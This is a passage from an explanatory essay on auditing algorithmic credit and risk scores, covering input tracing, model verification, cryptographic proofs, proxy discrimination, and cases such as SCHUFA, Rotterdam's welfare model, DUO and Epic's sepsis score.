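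An auditor who sees only coarse answers can miss small effects. Suppose a change of address lowers everyone's score by 6 points, but the auditor sees only each person's class, and each class is 67 points wide, as two of SCHUFA's are. If scores are spread evenly within the classes, only about 9 percent of people change class. The auditor would need to test 32 records for a 95 percent chance of seeing the effect, whereas exact scores would reveal it from one person's scores before and after the change.

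A company can also make its explanations and its answers to auditors misleading.

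## What can an auditor verify with the model itself?

An auditor who has the model can look for unused fields directly instead of relying on the company's answers. A field cannot affect the result if its weight is zero in a point score, or if no tree splits on it in a boosted-tree model. A short program can check every weight or split in seconds, even if the model is too large for a person to follow.

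A field can appear in a model's splits without affecting the score. Suppose one tree adds 0.3 to the log-odds of everyone over 50, and another subtracts 0.3 from the log-odds of the same people. Both trees split on age, but changing an applicant's age never changes the total. Such exact cancellation should be rare, so a field that appears in the splits probably does affect the score. But an auditor who wants to accuse a lender of using age needs stronger evidence than the presence of age in the splits.

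### Settling the question for a tree model's score

An auditor can determine exactly which fields affect a tree model's numerical score. The algorithm in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) rewrites the model, without changing any score, as a constant plus a curve for each field, a table for each pair of fields, and so on up to the largest combination in any tree. Trees that cancel each other out add nothing to these terms, so a field has no effect exactly when every term containing it is zero. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses this kind of rewriting to turn shallow trees into charts. Deep trees produce terms with too many fields to plot, but a computer can still check whether those terms are zero.

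A quicker check uses averages. The auditor imagines a population in which all the fields are independent and picks the proportions at random. For example, 37.2 percent of people might have a missed payment and 61.9 percent a new account. The model's average score for this population is easy to calculate. The auditor multiplies the number at the end of each path through each tree by the chance of following that path, then adds up the results. The auditor does this for two randomly chosen mixes of ages.

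Rounding errors aside, the score must use age if the averages differ, and it almost certainly doesn't if they are equal. For example, suppose being young added a point for people with a missed payment and subtracted one for everyone else. These effects would cancel only if exactly half the population had a missed payment, and a random percentage is almost never exactly 50.

### Why the question is hard in general

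The averages are easy to calculate only because a tree model adds up the outputs of its trees. No known method is fast for every model. To see why, consider the rule "F and z", where F is any yes-or-no formula, such as "(missed payment or new account) and (no missed payment or many applications)", and z is a field that does not occur in F.

If some record makes F true, switching z for that record switches the result, so the rule uses z. If no record does, the result is always "no", and the rule doesn't use z. Anyone who could always tell whether such rules use z could therefore tell whether any given formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, like the search for the best whole-number points. Neural networks can represent any rule of this kind, so the same difficulty applies to them.

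Checking whether a field can change a decision, and not just the score, is also hard for much simpler models. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that this is NP-hard even when every tree has only one split. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with 10,000 points or more, and applying by phone adds 1 point. The phone field changes the score, but it changes a decision only if an applicant's other points can add up to exactly 9,999. Finding out whether some numbers in a long list of large ones add up to a given total is NP-hard.

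Most point scores don't have this problem because their points are small. SCHUFA's new score runs only from 100 to 999, so a computer can quickly list every total that the other criteria can produce.

### Which models escape, and how far solvers reach

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about single decisions for different types of model. One such question is how few fields would have to change to reverse a refusal. A computer can answer it quickly for a decision tree or a linear model, but the problem is NP-complete for neural networks.

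*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) covers the auditor's question of whether a field can change the decision for any record. For a single decision tree, a program can find out by comparing pairs of leaves, the end points of the tree. A tree with 200 leaves has 19,900 pairs. If the field is age, the program checks, for each pair with different outcomes, whether a person could move from one leaf to the other by changing only their age. For neural networks, and for linear models with a cut-off, the problem is coNP-complete. An example of the field changing a decision is then easy to check once someone has found it, but no known method always rules out such examples quickly.

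Using fewer trees can solve the problem, but making the trees in a large model smaller does not. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved this for several kinds of explanation of single decisions. Roughly, this is because a program can go through every combination of leaves if there are few trees. Three trees with 32 leaves each have at most 32,768 combinations, while 500 trees with only two leaves each can have a 151-digit number of combinations.

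These results describe the worst case, and solvers often do much better on real models. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, built an early one for tree models. Varshney and colleagues' newer program, SViM, describes two imaginary applicants with a set of equations and inequalities:

1. Each applicant follows exactly one path through each tree.
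2. The two applicants have the same values for every field except the one under test.
3. One applicant's total is above the cut-off and the other's is below it.

A general-purpose optimiser then either finds such a pair, which proves that the model uses the feature, or proves that none exists. SViM can handle models of up to 800 trees of depth 8. It solved all 1,290 test problems on models with yes-or-no outcomes within the one-hour limit for each, using one processor core. Ahmad and colleagues' solver ran out of time on 205 of them.

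This is limited evidence about a real credit score for two reasons. The yes-or-no models had only 8 to 22 fields. The tests also required the two applicants to be on opposite sides of the cut-off and some distance from it, so even if no such pair exists, the field could still change close decisions. To rule that out, an auditor has to set the distance to zero.

Many of the pairs that such solvers find are also unrealistic. SViM can favour common values and avoid regions of the data with no people, which cut the average distance between its examples and the nearest real record from 0.57 to 0.17. This makes an example more convincing as evidence that the model uses a feature. But if the program excludes the empty regions entirely, a proof that the model doesn't use a feature no longer covers unusual future applicants who fall in those regions.

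A single pair of records doesn't show how often a field matters. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) divide all possible records into regions where the score is constant, then estimate the number of regions in which changing the field can move the score by more than a chosen amount (*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*). Their program's estimates have a guaranteed margin of error, and they tested it on models with 10 to 100 trees. But the program counts a region with no applicants the same as one with thousands, so an auditor still needs past records to find out how many people the field affects.

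### Keeping the field away from the model

An auditor can avoid most of this mathematics by showing that the field never reaches the model. If the lender deletes the date of birth before the first calculation, the score can't use it, whether the model is a short sum or a neural network. The auditor then has to check the data pipeline, which is usually ordinary code, but doesn't need to examine how the model works internally.

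To do this, the auditor starts with the numbers that enter the model and works backwards until every path ends in a raw data field. For an imaginary lender, part of the trail might look like this:

| Input to the model | What it comes from | What the auditor does next |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first account | Date of birth and opening date | Records the date of birth as an input |
| Recent credit applications | The credit bureau's list of inquiries | Reads the code that decides which inquiries count |
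| Credit bureau score | A formula that the bureau holds | Asks the bureau for its inputs and the version |
| 64 numbers that summarise spending | Every transaction in the account | Lists every field that the summarising network reads |

Auditors often can't get past the third row. A lender can truthfully say that its own model has no age field while buying a score that uses age, as a German bank might with one of SCHUFA's older scores. If the bureau won't disclose its formula, the auditor can't confirm that the lender's decisions are independent of age, however carefully they check the lender's code.

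The numbers in the last row are an embedding, a neural network's summary of a large amount of data. Each number can depend on every transaction, so looking for a zero weight next to "income" or "rent" doesn't help. The auditor has to treat the network that produces the embedding as part of the score.

Some fields enter the system for reasons unrelated to risk. The lender may need the date of birth to find the right credit file, and an auditor who changed it might get back another person's file, or none. That would change the score even if the formula ignores age. To separate this effect from any effect of age in the formula, the auditor can keep the credit file the lender originally received and change the date only in the later steps.

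An auditor can check the tracing by replacing the field with random values and rerunning the pipeline. If any model input changes, the auditor has missed a path. Even if none changes, rarely used code could still read the field in other cases, so deleting the field at the start is better evidence than any number of reruns.

### When the input is a person's whole history

Tracing each feature to its raw fields works well if the model's inputs are separate facts, such as account age and number of late payments. Some recent credit models take a customer's transactions directly as input, and an auditor learns little about these models from even a complete and correct list of fields.

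Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, uses a model called nuFormer to make credit decisions for more than 100 million customers. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes the model. It reads the amount, date and text description of each transaction, and can take in roughly 160 transactions at once. It combines these with 291 conventional features, including credit bureau scores. nuFormer's AUC was 1.25 percent higher than that of boosted trees with the conventional features alone, an increase that would take an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81.

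The bank found that it could drop 90 percent of the hand-made transaction features that nuFormer had made redundant, without losing accuracy. A published list of inputs would then be shorter, even though the new model uses individual purchases where the old one used averages.

Revolut, a British financial technology company, has built a model that can read even more, up to 6,500 events per person (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026, *PRAGMA*). The events include payments, trades, messages from the company and activity in the app. The model was trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records. On credit scoring, the largest version had an AUC 12.4 percent higher than that of Revolut's existing model, but the company does not disclose the actual AUCs. The paper reports only tests on past data, so it is unclear whether the model makes live credit decisions.

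PRAGMA has about 60 types of field, few enough to list on one page. Its vocabulary for their values has about 28,000 entries, including word fragments that combine to spell any description. One field might be "description", and a payment's description could name a pharmacy, a church or a trade union. The score almost certainly uses this field, but a customer would rather know whether buying medicine lowers their score.

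Other payment companies are working on similar models. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on assessing businesses from their cash flow, describes one from Visa that was trained on six billion card transactions and has a separate entry for each merchant.

An auditor with access to such a model can replace the pharmacy payments in real histories with supermarket payments and see whether the scores change. A changed score proves that the model uses the pharmacy payments, but the auditor cannot prove that it never uses them, because there are far too many possible histories to try. If a law prohibited the use of medical purchases, the lender would have to filter them out before the history reaches the model, and the auditor would check the filter. Removing these purchases is harder than deleting a date of birth, because the filter has to recognise every pharmacy from a short and often abbreviated description.

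### What access revealed in Rotterdam

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model shows what an outsider can learn from a model that is available but unreadable. The Dutch city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank around 30,000 people on welfare, and investigated the 1,000 or so with the highest scores each year, on average. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation working with the magazine WIRED, spent nearly two years obtaining the model.

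The journalists' count of 315 inputs matches the one in *rotterdam risk scores*, a web page about the disclosed model. The city trained the model on these variables, which include age, gender, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model has 500 boosted trees with up to nine questions each, or at most 4,500 in all. A program can list every variable that appears in these questions, and the score never uses any input missing from that list.

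Rotterdam handed over the code, the list of variables and eventually the model file, but refused to release the training data. It then sent charts of each variable in a web file that accidentally contained the training data, without names or addresses. Of the dozens of cities the journalists approached, only Rotterdam gave them this much access, and Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

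To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and ran the model on both. Being a woman raised the score by almost 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original data, women scored only 0.01 higher than men, because other differences between the two groups partly hid the effect of gender. An auditor who had only compared the past scores of men and women would have underestimated this effect. Age mattered much more, and could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

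The journalists tested all 315 variables in this way, but changing one variable at a time can understate the effect of a group of related ones. About 20 variables concerned language. When the journalists changed the variables that measure Dutch skills at the same time, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Another variable had codes for 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and they were over-represented among the highest scores. The auditor can prove that the score uses this variable, but the city admitted that it did not understand the code 0, and nobody else seems to know what it means.

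The journalists could not test every combination of variables. Even if each variable had only two values, the number of combinations would be 95 digits long. Instead, they built a few profiles, such as a single mother with money problems, from traits that raised the score individually or came up in their interviews. They could have missed a rule that applies only to some other combination.

An auditor could use the averages calculation from earlier in this section to determine whether each of the 315 variables affects the score. Determining whether a variable could change who gets investigated is harder, because Rotterdam picked the people at the top of a ranking, so the cut-off depended on everyone else's scores that year.

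Even with access to the model, the journalists could not check whether the people it flagged had broken the rules more often, or whether it made more mistakes about some groups, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model learned to score young people from very few examples, even though age was its most important variable.

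The code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged too many people of a particular age or gender, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. An auditor can learn what a system is capable of by reading its code, but needs other evidence to establish what happened in practice.

### Is this the model that made the decisions?

The journalists' findings apply to the version that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, and only 70 percent of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 version. The later list of variables could badly mislead someone flagged in 2018.

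A company could also deliberately show the auditor a different model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to cheat: using one model for predictions and another for explanations, switching models for certain people, or changing the model after the audit.

Good version records make this harder. For every decision, the lender can store the score, the data as it stood at the time, and a fingerprint of the model and the pipeline code. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. If anyone changes even one weight, the fingerprint changes, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

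Publishing the fingerprint before the audit commits the lender to one model. If the score's formula is short, though, a competitor could compute the fingerprints of millions of likely formulas and look for a match. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random number, which the lender reveals only to the auditor.

A commitment shows that the file hasn't changed since a certain date, but the lender could commit to one model and use another. To check, the auditor can choose past decisions at random, run the committed model on the stored data, and compare the results with the recorded scores. If all 300 decisions in a sample match, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the mismatch rate is below 1 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the search for rarely used fields.

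A lender that makes a million decisions a year could still have almost 10,000 mismatches. The auditor has to choose which decisions to check, since the lender could otherwise pick ones that match. The auditor should also compare some recorded scores with the letters that applicants received, in case the lender has rewritten its records.

Replay can also test the list of inputs, even for a model that nobody can read. The auditor gives the model only the fields that the lender says it uses and leaves everything else blank. If the model still reproduces all 300 scores, the auditor can conclude, with the same confidence, that those fields were enough to produce the recorded score in at least 99 percent of decisions.

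A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Braithwaite and colleagues point out that bank transactions change after the fact, for example when a pending payment goes through or the bank reverses it. An auditor who replayed old decisions using today's records would therefore find mismatches even if the lender had never changed its model. For the same reason, Nubank runs its model on the transactions as they stood on the day of the score, and compares current records with old snapshots. This uncovered a case in which early repayments of "buy now, pay later" purchases had changed the recorded times of transactions.

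### Proofs about a secret model

Replay requires the lender to show the model to somebody. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender could keep the model secret and still prove a statement such as "the committed model gives this applicant a risk of 27 percent". The lender's computer translates the calculation into a large set of equations. It then produces a short proof that the lender knows secret numbers satisfying all the equations and matching the commitment. The auditor can check the proof quickly and learns nothing else about the numbers.

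*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZKAudit that uses such proofs. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and weights, and receives the result with a proof that it is correct. For example, the auditor could ask whether all the weights leading from the date of birth into a neural network are zero. If they are, the network doesn't use that input, and the auditor learns this without seeing any other weight.

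The cost of a ZKAudit audit started at $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. Checking one proof took about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture (its layout without the weights), and it can't detect tampering with the training data that happened before the company committed to that data.

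ExpProof is designed for people who receive a decision. The bank commits to its model, then sends each customer a prediction, an explanation and a proof that the explanation came from the committed model. The explanations use LIME, a method that makes up records similar to the customer's, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results. For neural networks with standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

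The proof shows that the bank followed the LIME procedure, but LIME only approximates the model, and only near one person's record. The explanation may omit a field that matters for other customers, so a valid proof does not make it a complete list of inputs.

At 1.5 minutes per proof, a lender with a million applicants a year would need about three such servers running around the clock. Nubank, which rescores its customers every day, would need more than 100,000, and proofs for a model as large as nuFormer would probably take longer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters. It proposes instead that a protected part of a chip run the model and sign a statement of which program it ran, though the auditor then has to trust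 the hardware.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) compares these options and recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request, sampling for systems that make many decisions in quick succession, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it. Sampling fits well with replay. The lender could commit to its model, its stored data and all its scores, and then prove only the 300 scores that the auditor picks at random. At ExpProof's maximum time, those proofs would take one server seven and a half hours.

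Even then, a proof covers only the calculation that the lender put into it. If that calculation starts from finished features, the proof doesn't cover the code that produced them. The lender could prove that its model has no date-of-birth input while earlier code uses the date of birth to compute "age at first account". To cover that code, the proof would have to start from the raw records, and someone would still have to check that those records are genuine.

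## Does a correct list of inputs show what information the score uses?

Suppose an auditor checks a lender's whole pipeline and confirms that the list of model inputs is correct and includes neither age nor date of birth. The scores may still vary with age almost as much as if age were an input, because the model still receives proxies such as account age.

### A hundred weak clues

The formula for diminishing returns, used earlier for the accuracy of predicting default, also applies to predicting an excluded attribute. Suppose a lender has deleted age, and applicants over 40 average 0.2 standard deviations higher than younger ones on each remaining feature. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing who is over 40, with an AUC of 0.56. The table shows the AUC from adding up more of them, where *r* is the correlation between features within each age group.

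| Number of features | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for age if *r* = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| AUC for age if *r* = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| AUC for age if *r* = 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.92 | over 0.99 | 1 |

Features from a single credit file overlap heavily, which keeps the limit low. Shopping, location and phone records overlap less with the file and with each other. The new data sources that most improve a score's accuracy may therefore also reveal the most about the attributes that the lender deleted.

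An auditor who tests the features one at a time will miss how well they predict age together, since an AUC of 0.56 for a single feature looks harmless. Deleting the features that best predict age doesn't help much either. With *r* = 0.01, dropping 10 of the 100 features lowers the AUC for age only from 0.842 to 0.835.

Still, the score may not use what the inputs reveal about age, just as the shop could infer pregnancy but made no use of it. If age does not help predict default once the other facts are known, the model gains no accuracy by reconstructing it.

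### The input fallacy

Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that American lending law, and most proposals for updating it, rest on the mistaken belief that a lender can make an algorithm non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs. Gillis took real mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with more than 40 variables each, removed one protected attribute at a time, and tried to predict it from the remaining variables. The AUC was 0.84 for whether the applicant was older than the area's median age, and 0.90 for marital status. Most of the variables were traditional ones, so a lender with richer data could probably predict these attributes more accurately.

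Another of Gillis's examples is less reliable because its reported AUCs contradict its claim. Gillis writes that the mortgage variables identified Black borrowers more accurately than their postal areas did, and concludes that intuition is a poor guide to proxies. The reported AUCs are 0.79 for the mortgage variables and 0.86 for the postal areas. Perhaps someone swapped the two numbers.

How much does deleting an attribute change the predictions? Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, tested this on the same mortgage data, using about 50 variables. The data contain no defaults, so they simulated them from the lenders' approval decisions and matched the overall rate to published figures. They trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants and predicted the risk of 2,000 others, in three versions:

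1. With every variable, including race, the predicted risks differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants.
2. Without race, much of the difference remained.
3. Without race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the difference was smaller but still there.

This result is weaker evidence of hidden use of race than it seems. The simulation assumed that race has no direct effect on default, so using race would have done little to improve the forest's predictions, and deleting it could hardly have changed the scores much. The remaining gap may come from differences in income or debt. The experiment still shows that deleting race, and even its ten closest correlates, does not guarantee similar scores.

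Deleting an attribute can widen a gap between groups. Gillis gives the example of a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability when colleges discriminate against a minority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each group defaults 5 percent of the time and the other half 15 percent, so both groups average 10 percent. In the majority, which makes up 90 percent of borrowers, 80 percent of the safer half and 20 percent of the riskier half went to college. In the minority, the shares are 40 and 10 percent.

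A model without race predicts a risk of 7 percent for people who went to college and 12.7 percent for everyone else. Its average prediction is 11.3 percent for the minority and 9.9 percent for the majority. A model with race could give less weight to not having gone to college in the minority, and its average prediction for each group would match the true average of 10 percent.

How differently a score treats two groups depends on the applicants as well as the formula, so an auditor who has the complete formula still needs to know who the applicants are. Gillis and Spiess applied one prediction rule to applicants in Suffolk County, which includes the more urban parts of the Boston area, and to applicants in more rural parts. The racial groups had similar predicted risks in the rural areas but quite different ones in Suffolk County.

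### Erasing the traces of an attribute

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, propose a way to measure how much a model relies on an attribute through other features. The auditor changes those features until they no longer predict the attribute, then checks how much the model's accuracy falls. The auditor only needs to query the model, which stays unchanged.

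Suppose the attribute is being over 40, and the feature is account age. The auditor ranks the accounts separately within each age group. If the middle account is 4 years old among younger applicants and 12 among older ones, both middle applicants get an account age of 8. Everyone else also gets the value halfway between the two groups' values at their rank. Afterwards the two groups have the same distribution of account ages, and each person keeps their rank within their own group. The auditor does this for every feature and rescores everybody.

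In an artificial test, one feature was a row number, a second was twice that number and a third was its negative. A decision tree used only the first and was always right. An older method, similar to permutation importance, found that the second and third had no influence, which is true of direct influence. Adler and colleagues' method also removes a feature's traces from the other features. Accuracy fell to 50 percent when it was applied to the first feature and 53 percent when it was applied to either of the others, because removing the information in any one of them removes it from all three.

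They also tried it on a decision tree that uses census records to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Removing race and its traces from the records left 92 percent of the tree's predictions unchanged, compared with 87 percent for sex and 80 percent for age.

The method has several limits:

- The auditor must know the attribute for every person in the test data, even if the lender never collected it.
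- It adjusts features one at a time, so it can miss combinations. Suppose younger applicants have either a new account or a mortgage, while older ones have both or neither. If each feature is equally common in the two groups, the method changes nothing, and anyone who looks at both features can still tell the groups apart.
- The formal justification covers features that follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group.
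- If the model is inaccurate to begin with, the changes in accuracy are mostly noise. Adler and colleagues then count changed predictions instead.

The hundred weak clues in the table above would be an easy case, because the age groups there differ only in their averages. A large effect is harder to interpret. A score based only on missed payments would show an indirect influence of age if younger people missed more payments, even though missed payments are an obvious thing for a lender to consider. The method measures how much of the score's information is associated with age, but not whether the lender has a good reason to use that information.

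### Three known criteria and an unnoticed effect

A score can also indirectly reflect an excluded attribute through very few inputs. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO scored students who received a grant for living away from their parents, to decide whose address to check. The score ran from 0 to 180 and used three criteria: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents got higher scores.

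These inputs could be found without a sophisticated audit. Yet *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score's unequal effect on students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years. The score covered more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

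DUO had no record of students' migration background. The effect became visible after DUO asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for totals by country of birth and origin. Holstege and colleagues used these totals to check a method for detecting unequal treatment without data on background. The method sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters with very different rates of high-risk scores.

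| Typical students | Share of students | Scored as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, living far from parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational education, living near parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

If background made no difference within each cluster, these figures would mean that about 28 percent of students with a non-European background counted as high risk, compared with 18 percent of other students.

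The clustering used only the three criteria, so it mostly reproduced the scoring rule. The link to migration background came from the population totals. The audit could not establish whether students with high scores broke the rules more often, because DUO knew this only for the 3,179 students it had investigated.

### A sepsis score that followed the doctors

Sometimes an input carries information unrelated to a protected group. Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, sells a score that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a logistic regression whose inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score could look accurate by reflecting that suspicion.

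Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that doctors had begun to act. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

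| Predictions counted | AUC, Epic's score | AUC, model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | – |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any sign that doctors had begun to act | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Epic's sepsis score was no better than guessing before doctors acted. At Michigan's alert threshold, it flagged only a fifth of sepsis cases in time, and 95 percent of its alerts were for patients who did not develop sepsis. These results make it of little use as an early warning, despite its high AUC of 0.87 over the whole stay.

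The doctors' suspicion explains at most part of the decline. The model without orders also fell to the level of guessing, probably because hospitals know less about patients early in their stay. But Epic's score fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, which suggests that it relied on the orders. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, Epic's spokesperson replied that other organisations had published evidence that the score benefits patients. The score could rely on orders and still help patients, since an alert might help colleagues who haven't seen the first doctor's order act sooner.

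The second version, built from boosted trees and adjusted to each hospital system's data, does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when counting only predictions made before doctors acted. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

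The improvement may depend on which order counts as the first sign of suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the score on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Under the most common research definition of sepsis, the AUC did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. That definition itself requires cultures and antibiotics, so neither study can show whether the score finds patients whom doctors would have missed.

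The second version still includes medication among its inputs, so a list of input types would make the two versions look alike. The difference is visible only in the timing of the predictions. This matters because more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues.

### Which question each audit answers

Each of these audits answers a different question, and needs different evidence.

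| Audit | Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input audit | Can changing this field change a score? | The model and its pipeline; queries can prove use |
| Recovery test | Could someone work out the attribute from the inputs? | Input records that include the attribute |
| Indirect influence | How much do predictions change when the attribute's traces are gone? | Queries, and records that include the attribute |
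| Group comparison | Do two groups get different scores? | Past scores and at least totals for each group |
| Timing test | Does the score predict anything before people have noticed it? | Dated scores and dated actions |

A lender could pass the first audit for age and fail the next three. It could also fail the first and pass the fourth, if its model used age in a way that evened out scores across age groups.

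### What only an input list can do

Gillis and Spiess want regulators to rely more on comparing groups' scores, but they concede that a lender can guarantee that a variable never enters an algorithm, whereas a loan officer who has met an applicant can never prove that race played no part in the decision. Gillis adds that a ban on an input can be enforced as long as the lender documents its inputs. If the law forbids an act, such as using someone's religion to set a price, a list of inputs that shows whether the act took place is the right evidence, regardless of average prices.

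*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test, based on American employment law, for judging each input by the information it carries. As Gillis describes it, the test splits an input into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder, and excludes the input if the remainder is correlated with a protected attribute. This would exclude a single strong proxy but has trouble with a hundred weak ones, because a strict version would exclude nearly everything in a credit file and a lenient version would keep all hundred.

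Privacy is another reason to want the list of inputs. Suppose a bank's model uses payments to pharmacies, and ill and healthy customers happen to have the same average score. Comparing the two averages would not reveal a problem, but customers may reasonably object to the bank using their medical purchases at all.

A group comparison also misses mistakes about individuals. The US Federal Trade Commission found that 21 percent of the consumers it sampled had a confirmed error in at least one of their three credit reports. If such errors are equally common in every group, they create no difference between groups to detect. A Dutch student could have contested a wrongly recorded distance to their parents' home only if they knew that DUO used it.

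A correct list of inputs can even make a group comparison possible if the list is short. European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, so auditors often can't find out individuals' backgrounds. DUO's auditors didn't have to, because its three criteria, with a few bands each, gave only 160 combinations. Statistics Netherlands could report the share of students with a migration background in each one. With dozens of inputs, nearly all the combinations would be empty or too small to publish.

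## Should regulators require readable scores?

SCHUFA published its twelve criteria only after a long legal dispute over what a credit bureau must reveal. European and American law now requires many companies to disclose some of a score's inputs or to explain its results. These rules do not require a score that a person can read, and researchers disagree about whether regulators should require one.

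### What the EU's highest court requires

The dispute began when a lender refused a woman a loan because of information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

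In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that creating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. Under EU data protection law, people can demand meaningful information about such decisions, and a credit bureau can no longer avoid providing it by arguing that only the lender makes the decision.

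A second ruling dealt with how much the company must explain. It concerned the Austrian customer whose phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. According to a summary by Data Protection Hub, a website on data protection law, a full description of every step is not enough either.

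The court suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. With the toy loan score, a lender could write, "If your account were over two years old, your risk would be 27 percent instead of 50." A lender with three hundred boosted trees could write the same kind of sentence after running its model twice, so the ruling does not require a readable score. That sentence reveals only that the score uses account age. Companies also have a duty to say which data they used, which reveals more because it amounts to a list of inputs for one person's file.

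A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person being scored may see. The regulator or court has to balance that person's rights against the company's, not test whether the list of inputs it receives is correct.

### Germany's forbidden inputs

These rulings left the legal status of credit scoring in Germany uncertain. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that the first one brought scoring under the EU's general prohibition of automated decisions, which has only narrow exceptions. Germany responded by adding a new exception, § 37a, to its data protection act. The enacted text appears in a consumer credit law, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, Germany's official gazette. The law sets 20 November 2026 as the start date.

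Under § 37a, a company may create or use a score for decisions about contracts only if the score does not use:

- specially protected data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin,
- age, sex, name, or data from the person's use of social networks,
- payments into and out of bank accounts,
- address data.

The last ban appears to apply to SCHUFA's new score eight months after its launch, since time at the current address is worth up to 94 of its 999 points. The old law prohibited only scores based exclusively on address data. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, objected to the absolute ban while it was still a draft, but parliament kept it. SCHUFA could argue that time at an address is not address data, but that seems difficult because SCHUFA can't calculate it without a record of when the address changed.

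The ban on bank payments is just as far-reaching, because it would rule out credit models like those of Nubank and Revolut, which use a customer's individual transactions. A German auditor would not have to check whether a filter removes every payment to a pharmacy, because no bank payments may enter the score.

The ban on age doesn't cover proxies. SCHUFA can still give up to 69 points for the age of a person's oldest bank contract, and few 22-year-olds can earn the maximum.

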